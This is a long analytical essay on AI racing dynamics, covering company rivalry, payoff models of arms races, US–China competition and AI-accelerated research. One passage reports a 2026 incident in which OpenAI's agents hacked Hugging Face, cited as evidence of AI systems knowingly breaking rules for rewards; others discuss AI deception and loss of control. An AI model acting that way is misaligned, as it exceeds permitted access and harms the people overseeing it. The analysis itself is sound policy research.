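According to OpenAI's own figures in Fortune (2024), Musk gave it less than $45 million while it was a nonprofit, and other donors gave more than $90 million. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, and the universities closest behind it had 20 to 30 each. Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

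Karpathy argued that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure, while anyone could copy a published algorithm almost at once. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs, and Google could easily afford it. If Karpathy was right, this was the kind of race in which Emery and colleagues expect a lead to be fairly decisive. Musk wanted Tesla to fund OpenAI's work. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and wrote that December that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

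In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, with returns for the first round capped at 100 times the investment. In a draft of the announcement, Altman wrote that computing investment across the field was growing exponentially, so OpenAI had needed to scale much faster than planned. Rivalry was only part of the reason, because OpenAI had also fallen out with Musk, its best-known donor. Vinod Khosla, whose firm invested in the first round, told Fortune (2026) that Musk was holding the team "hostage" and that Altman had to look for money elsewhere. Khosla had a stake in the company, but Musk's emails show him threatening in 2017 to cut off funding.

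Microsoft's reasons are clearer. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates an email that later became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott admits that he dismissed the big AI labs while they were competing at games, but changed his mind when they applied the same infrastructure to language. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Google had had the original for at least six months by then. Scott wrote that looking into the gap between the two companies had left him "very, very worried".

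Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain "why I want us to do this", referring to a plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to Neowin's *Microsoft feared falling behind Google's AI advances, internal emails reveal*. By early 2026, Microsoft had invested $13.8 billion and owned 27 percent of the company, according to The Fletcher School. That investment was about a hundred times what OpenAI had raised in donations.

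Scott's fear was largely commercial. He cited Google Search's improved answers and Gmail's autocomplete, which he called "scarily good". In the parts of the email that the court released, he didn't express concern that Google would build something dangerous.

### Promising to stop, and a reason to keep going

OpenAI's founders saw the danger of a race. Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". That April, OpenAI published a Charter and committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

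In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team model, the leader skimps on precautions only because the second team might overtake it, so a credible promise from the second team to stay back would allow the leader to be completely safe. The promise in OpenAI's Charter was much weaker. OpenAI would judge for itself whether the other project was safety-conscious and would leave the details to case-by-case agreements, and the Charter gave no outsider the power to enforce the promise. And with several companies close behind the leader, a promise from one still leaves the threat from the others.

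In 2023 OpenAI still cited the clause, along with the cap on returns, as part of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the company's April 2026 statement of principles with the Charter and found that the new statement has no such promise. In it, OpenAI does say that it expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

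OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can justify racing on the same safety grounds, and when several do, they end up racing each other.

Anthropic was founded on similar reasoning. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues disagreed with OpenAI's direction, left, and started the company in 2021. Anthropic has long held that researchers need access to the most capable models to make them safe, which in practice has meant building such models. Its founders had been working at the leading developer of large language models, so fear of falling behind a rival explains little of their decision to leave, though their departure led to another company developing frontier models.

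### Google waits, then hurries

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google researchers described one called Meena in early 2020 and proposed a limited release. Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized by 9to5Google (2023). In May 2021 Google announced a successor, LaMDA, which was close in size and design to OpenAI's GPT-3. Google did not open LaMDA to the general public either.

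At a staff meeting shortly after ChatGPT came out, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. But that same month, Google's management declared a "code red". Grant and Metz reported for the New York Times that chief executive Sundar Pichai redirected numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build AI products before a conference in May.

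Google held its chatbot back until someone else had a popular one, then hurried to release its own. This is the best evidence that competition changed what a company did. It is weaker evidence that Google would have sacrificed profit for safety, because the delay also protected its main business. Executives feared that a chatbot could hurt more than $200 billion in search advertising, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. A company that dominates a market has less to gain from a product that might replace its own, even if that product is safe.

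### Would one developer have been slower?

If Google had been the only serious developer, the public would probably have waited longer for a chatbot. The case that research would also have been slower is weaker. Google kept building larger models while it withheld Meena and LaMDA, and Scott complained in 2019 that it was already putting BERT-like models into Search. It was funding DeepMind's research on a large scale when OpenAI was barely a year old. Anthropic also continued its research while holding back a model. It has said that it trained its first Claude model in spring 2022, used it at first for safety research, and released it in 2023, when other public systems had narrowed the gap.

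OpenAI also made its own biggest leap without a competitor close enough in language models to force it. GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion, about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. OpenAI seems to have made the jump because its researchers expected larger models to work better.

However, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on computers provided by Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI partly because Scott was worried about Google. The researchers may have wanted a larger model even without a rival, but they needed someone to pay for it, and competition between Microsoft and Google helped them get the money.

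Some of OpenAI's research would have happened without OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, had come from Google, and some of his colleagues might have done much the same work there. Part of the money spent on the rivalry only raised the pay of researchers both labs wanted.

An agreement among several developers might have slowed things more than a single developer would have. A limit on the size of training runs would have covered research as well as release. It would also have addressed Musk's worry in 2018 and Scott's in 2019, since both concerned how far ahead Google was. Altman's 2015 email said that stopping AI was "almost definitely not" possible, but people have slowed valuable technologies before. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Early researchers of recombinant DNA organized a moratorium and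 then guidelines that ruled out some experiments. Many countries barely pursue human cloning, although they never explicitly agreed not to. Technologies can also be delayed without deliberate restraint. Penicillin was discovered in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939, while bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year. These cases don't show that AI companies would have agreed to a limit in 2015, but they suggest Altman was too confident.

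Competition between companies very likely brought more money into AI, sooner, and led to the public getting chatbots earlier than Google would have released them otherwise. It is much less clear that competition was necessary for developing powerful AI.

### Four causes that "Moloch" runs together

Of these causes, a competitive trap requires only fear of rivals. Microsoft feared losing customers, while Altman and Musk feared that the wrong people would control AI. An agreement would remove both fears if everyone able to build the technology joined and members could check on each other. The fears would return if even one capable company stayed out.

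Expected profit is different because even a company without competitors wants it. In a September 2017 email to Musk and Altman, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. A joint slowdown removes the gains from winning rivals' customers, but there is still profit in selling something new, and every participating company would lose some of that profit by waiting.

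Scientific ambition might survive even a ban on commercial products. Scott was struck by the scale of ambition at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, which drove everything from the design of data centers to programming tools. Grace's list of reasons people give against slowing AI includes the appeal of understanding minds well enough to build new ones, which can make it hard to feel that one shouldn't. An agreement could remove the rush to be first, but researchers would still want to build such minds.

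People who believe strongly in AI's benefits see joint restraint as a loss. Grace describes people who hope that AI will give them very long lives and who fear dying just before it arrives. The software engineer and blogger Sean Goedecke thinks much of the activity in AI labs comes from a wish to build a "machine god" that could coordinate for everyone and so end Moloch. He also claims, without offering evidence, that every well-known lab chief has read and been influenced by Alexander's blog. If he is even partly right, some people are building AI faster because they want to escape competitive traps, and their rivals' promise to slow down would not satisfy them.

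The wish to be in charge is common to these four. In 2026 remarks quoted by PC Gamer, Altman wrote that a "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI makes people do crazy things. A dispute over control had already arisen at OpenAI in 2017, when Musk insisted on initial control of a planned for-profit company. Sutskever and Brockman warned him that the structure could let him become the sort of dictator they had founded OpenAI to prevent. This dispute was within one organization, so having only one AI developer would not have prevented it.

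### Does racing pay if the danger is shared?

Grace doubts that fear of rivals justifies racing even for a selfish developer. She starts with an ordinary arms race. Two players have 10 units each, and building weapons uses up 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, for a net gain of 9. If both build, each loses 1. Building is better whatever the other player does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

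She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both players lose their 10 units. Building alone now means an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, which is worth −1 on average. The full table, with the first player's payoff first, is:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| You build | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

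Each player's best choice is now to do whatever the other does, which makes this an assurance game. If disaster were certain, nobody would gain by building.

Her example extends to any chance of disaster *p*. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p* and holding back is worth 0, so building is better only if *p* is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90 percent. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 45 percent and an assurance game when *p* is between 45 and 90 percent.

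Surveyed AI researchers give estimates well below that range. Grace reports a median estimate of a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity, which would still produce an arms race in her own example. But she points out that extinction is far worse than a loss of 10 units in a game where building is a loss of 1. If a disaster is a loss of *D* units, building alone is the better choice only when *p* is less than 9/(10 + *D*). At a 7 percent risk, a developer whose rival holds back does better to hold back too once *D* reaches about 119. The developer would therefore only have to consider extinction about 12 times as bad as losing the race.

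The 90 percent limit stays the same however large *D* is. In Grace's example, a second builder adds no danger, so a cautious player can't reduce the risk by holding back once a rival is building.

Founders could still object that one who discounts the danger can push another who takes it seriously into building. Suppose one founder puts the risk at 5 percent and another at 50, with *D* back at 10. The first builds regardless of what the second does. The second would prefer to hold back if the first did, but sees the first building and builds too, because −6 is better than −10. Grace partly accepts this objection, saying that it doesn't necessarily make sense to do nothing if an opponent misunderstands the game and is racing anyway. She also recommends talking to the opponent.

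Grace also has a separate model for the case where talking fails. Each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. The rival puts all its effort into speed. An unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and full attention to safety reduces a player's chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. The player still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than the chance of winning. Grace warns that such models are probably not very good and that the answer changes with the numbers. The result here depends heavily on the rival using the other side's safety research.

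*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, April 2026) restates the point with an analogy. Cities are hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies bring in theirs, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that everyone is hurrying doesn't prove that hurrying is wise. The analogy fits people who fear a disaster better than Microsoft in 2019, which worried about falling behind in search and email.

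### How far companies were in a trap

Up to 2025, the companies clearly met one of the three conditions for a trap, because nothing enforced restraint. No American law limited how fast a developer could improve its models, and the Charter's promise depended on OpenAI alone. Enforcement was possible in principle, since most of the leading companies were subject to the same legislature.

Racing was the best choice for some companies regardless of what their rivals did, but not for all. Google was content to wait while others waited, as a player in an assurance game would be. OpenAI had no search business to protect and could win customers by releasing a chatbot whether or not Google released one. One such challenger is enough to start a race, because the incumbent's best response is to follow.

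The weakest part of the case is the claim that the companies would have preferred joint restraint. Google probably did prefer the quiet years before ChatGPT. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to avoid a race, yet racing turned a small nonprofit into one of the most valuable companies in the world. The published emails contain no attempt to arrange a joint slowdown with Google. A founder who expects large benefits and little danger may prefer a world where everybody builds AI.

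Musk's actions in 2023 show how hard it is to infer a preference from conduct. In March he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab paused. In a mid-May email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he wrote about chip purchases that his new AI company, xAI, would pay for. He might have sincerely wanted everyone to stop and seen that nobody would, or he might have wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up.

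The remedy would also have differed between companies. In 2022, a believable promise that nobody else would release a chatbot might have been enough for Google to hold back. OpenAI stood to gain from releasing one even if Google waited, so it would have needed a penalty for releasing it or some compensation for the gains it gave up by waiting.

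## Whether the rivalry between the United States and China is a trap

A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. The race between the countries affects the race between the companies, because a US government that fears China will hesitate to slow down its own companies.

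### The case for racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the view they oppose. It assumes that developers could build AGI soon and rests on three more contested premises.

One claim is that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. AGI could automate most work, including research, so the country that had it would pull ahead in technology and production, and then in weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage".

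Advocates also hold that China will seek this advantage. According to *counter considerations on ai arms races*, a post on LessWrong, they usually claim that China would race whatever the United States did, and that trying diplomacy first therefore has little point.

The remaining premise is that a Chinese victory would be worse than the risks of racing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it did so before the United States. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that allied democracies scale up quickly while denying their rivals key chips. Under his plan, authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face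 a stronger, AI-equipped military.

By September 2026 Amodei was calling for slower development, but only by as much as the American lead allowed. His reasons, quoted in *The Race to What* (Bauschard, 2026), were that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing", and that if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

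If all three premises are true, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Advocates of a US lead argue that it would help with safety. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could use part of a "healthy lead" to work on alignment, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This fits the two-team race model, in which the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. Advocates also argue that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so a slowdown would delay their work too.

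### Would the winner really dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the first premise by imagining AI capability as a series of numbered levels. Perhaps a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Reaching a level first would then be worth little without a long lead. People who favor racing tend instead to picture a single level at which a country could dominate everyone below it.

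They doubt that anyone could keep such a lead. A rival can train on the outputs of the leader's models, steal the models themselves, or sabotage the leader's data centers. Experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means holding off a determined and well-resourced state.

An advocate can reply that once AI systems do AI research, a small lead could grow quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, but point out that developers would also be most likely to lose control of their systems at that stage, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. This risk makes winning less attractive, but it doesn't show that the lead would stay small.

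Military power also depends on more than software. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, lists minerals, factories, energy, engineers and logistics. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories and vehicles. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* likewise argues that neither country can achieve true technological dominance.

If these critics are right, neither side can win the race decisively, which makes restraint easier to sustain. But states would still compete, because even a modest advantage in drones or cyberattacks is worth having, and they can get trapped pursuing modest gains. Bauschard himself agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. *Against racing to AGI* doesn't address this ordinary competition because it defines racing as the pursuit of decisive advantage.

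### What winning would cost

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) grants that superintelligence would be decisive, and that states know this and care most about their own survival. It argues that these assumptions are reasons not to race.

To be decisive, superintelligence would have to overcome a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If China saw an American project nearing success, it would have reason to attack data centers or chip factories first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might hide the project, but the data centers it would need are hard to hide. Or China might expect to win the race itself, in which case the United States wouldn't have a comfortable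 lead to use for safety work.

Spies make the problem worse. If they can steal the work, the lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI, and a system able to defeat every army would also threaten its owner. Loss of control is more likely if AI gives one state a decisive advantage, because only very rapid progress would put that state so far ahead of every other, and rapid progress gives researchers little time to develop methods of control.

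If the United States did keep control of the system, whoever ran it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. That would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. Someone who favors racing could still reply that a risk of dictatorship at home is better than near-certain domination by a foreign dictatorship.

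Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI as the three dangers. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would provoke an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Taiwan, which China and the United States might fight over anyway, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

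All of this is conjecture about a technology nobody has built. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in military conflict with the leader, but players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war. Rendall's two co-authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the agreement between those papers is not independent support.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the United States reaches superintelligence without provoking an attack and can then either intimidate China into a safety regime or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The American government must also want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They are less confident than Amodei about the safety of American AI. They cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI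 company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain rewards.

### When holding back is the better choice

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of why a state might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore builds, because that carries the lower risk of disaster.

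The example leaves out factors that could change the result. Waiting would be safer if building also added more than 10 percentage points of risk from war, or if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building superintelligence from 20 percent to 5 percent.

When they include all the dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

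Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs in stages until they reach an assurance game. The table compares three of these stages with Katzke and Futerman's numbers. The last column shows how likely a state must think its rival is to hold back before holding back becomes its own better choice.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
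| Case for racing, per Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never enough |
| With more danger and a less decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never enough |
| With the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 11% |

*Against racing to AGI* claims that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the second row, but racing there still never does worse than holding back, and it does better unless the rival is certain to hold back. The paper's objections to racing therefore aren't enough to get the two countries out of the trap. They get out when the paper raises the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, on the expectation that cooperation and deterrence will reduce the risks. A reader who expects little from cooperation has no reason to make that change.

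Katzke and Futerman's low threshold also depends on a debatable payoff. They conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect, but they score holding back alone only one point below a race. People who fear conquest would score it much lower. If it were worth −20 instead of 0, a state would need to be more than 72 percent confident that its rival was holding back before it did the same. This would still be an assurance game, but inspections would have to be much better.

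Inspections are difficult in arms control generally because inspectors must see enough to tell whether a state is cheating without learning its military secrets. Drawing on research into past treaties, Katzke and Futerman argue that control works best when military uses are easy to tell from civilian ones and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. Most AI meets neither condition. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both, since it would need enormous and visible data centers, but military and civilian uses would be harder to tell apart if superintelligence grew out of the general models that companies already sell. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and distributed computing to eventually make giant data centers unnecessary. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms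 control as a poor fit for AGI and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

States could also enforce restraint without a treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that each state threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this approach might gain time but are unsure whether it is wise. If data centers became hard to hack, missile strikes might be the only credible threat left, and a state could launch them because it misjudged what a rival was training.

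Sharing safety research is less risky and needs no agreement. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. States could still take more risks if they think AI is safer, which would cancel some of the benefit.

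### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later explain how such talk could start a race. They argue that a state that races, or seems about to, can persuade its rival that racing is necessary and that mutual restraint is hopeless.

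In an assurance game, speeches can start a race without changing the payoffs. Suppose China's best choice is to hold back as long as it thinks the United States is more likely than not to do the same. It puts that chance at 60 percent, then lowers it to 40 after a series of American speeches about dominance. China's best choice is now to race. When it builds new data centers, the Americans who gave the speeches conclude that they were right. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference because China would already be racing.

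Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, later concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He also wrote an article for The Wire China titled *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

Much of the evidence comes from Transformer's article, which draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on getting AI into ordinary industries. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body compares AI to steam engines and electricity. The government has made no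 concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, a fraction of what Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI.

American companies also had reasons to promote the story. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". These motives are a reason to check the story, but they don't make it false.

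The evidence about China has limits too. A government could pursue superintelligence without announcing it, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are aiming for AGI. China may be spending less because it lacks the means to spend more. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. At least until China can buy more chips, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is unable to race or unwilling to.

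If China doesn't want to race to superintelligence, Americans who race because of China are acting on a mistaken belief, and better information could change their minds. If China would join a race only once it saw the United States racing, the two are in an assurance game. The public record fits either case better than a prisoner's dilemma. The record doesn't show that China is indifferent to competition, since in 2017 China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

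### How far the United States could slow down

Even if China kept racing, the United States might be able to slow down somewhat without losing its lead. ChinaTalk estimated in late 2026 that Chinese developers were 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely.

The smaller figure comes mainly from the research group Epoch, which found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch measures the gap by public release dates. ChinaTalk would add two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly.

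For the larger figure, ChinaTalk relies on the think tank IFP. Leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs recover 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. That leaves 6.5 months, close to what Epoch found by comparing models. But the evidence on distillation is scarce, and other estimates vary considerably.

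ChinaTalk compares the Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. Besides distillation, these labs can buy training data more cheaply a few months after American labs paid full price, copy methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. If the American labs slow down, the Chinese labs get less of this help.

If American labs held each new model back for another six months of safety tests, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more. IFP's figures imply that each of the four doublings in a 16-fold advantage adds a little over three months to the lead. If American labs gave up half their computing power, they would lose roughly that much of their lead and still be ahead.

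This calculation assumes that computing power will continue to relate to progress as it has in the past, which may not hold if AI systems take over much of the research. American labs are also trying to stop distillation by other means. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The better those safeguards work, the less a release delay would slow China. They may work least well for coding, because users can see a model's code and actions even when its reasoning is hidden.

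ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate AI. In the payoff tables, the side that is ahead loses less by being careful alone if its rival depends on following it. If that loss is small enough, being careful becomes its best choice even while the rival races. Amodei's rule that democracies may slow only by the size of their lead would then allow a longer slowdown than it first appears to. This reasoning does not apply to a complete stop, because Chinese labs could learn from everything the Americans had built and then continue on their own.

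### What the two governments say

The American government has rejected a slowdown. In September 2026, as Amodei and others called for one, President Trump said that keeping AI in check took only a smart president. He declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had written earlier that year that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

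Trump's officials often mean something different by the race than Aschenbrenner does. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology instead of Chinese. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The administration also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions, which makes little sense if the race is for decisive advantage. Officials who expect large profits and no superintelligence have little reason to prefer joint restraint. If they speak for the government, the United States is racing because it wants to, and is not in a trap.

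China's official plans present AI mainly as a way to grow the economy. Some people in China want stricter safety rules, and American statements have made their work harder. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new American action plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, undercut people arguing for such rules.

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. Transformer reported earlier in 2026 that they were considering official discussions on AI, with Bessent leading for the United States. That September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither the dialogue nor the channel penalizes racing, so they would help mainly if the two countries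 are in an assurance game or have misread each other.

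## How AI strengthens the competition that produces it

The argument's second step is that AI intensifies the competition that produced it. It could do so through four feedback loops: AI speeds up AI research, earns money that pays for more computing power, gives an advantage to organizations that let it make decisions, and learns to deceive when developers train it to win audiences. A loop can speed up AI development without making the race harder to leave.

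### AI research done by AI

A model that writes code and runs experiments helps its developer build the next model sooner, and that model helps more with the one after it. A developer that pauses therefore gives up both the new model and the research help it would have provided.

The main measurements come from the developers. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

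Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make the same small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Another Claude model judged the answers, and the test included only cases where the researcher had gone wrong, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers in general.

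In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Again, Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Yet the company has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

OpenAI's figures are similarly mixed. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This counts how long the agents ran, and an hour of an agent's work need not be worth an hour of a person's. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI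 expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

One reason is that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/16 of its original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

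Outsiders can check little of this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and concluded that the company's staff survey was little evidence of the level of risk. METR questioned the sample size and the wording of the questions, and earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but some of the same doubts apply to a poll about Mythos Preview. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes the public evidence as depending almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. This lack of information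 is itself a problem in an assurance game, because a developer can't trust a rival to hold back if it can't see how fast the rival's research is going.

### Whether the research loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The loop sustains itself if

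(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points from better algorithms) > 1.

The estimated return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. The middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means that each point on the index must raise research effort by at least about 15 percent.

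At that rate, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. This increases research effort by about 1 percent, which eventually produces another 1 percent gain in efficiency. At a lower rate, each gain is smaller than the one before.

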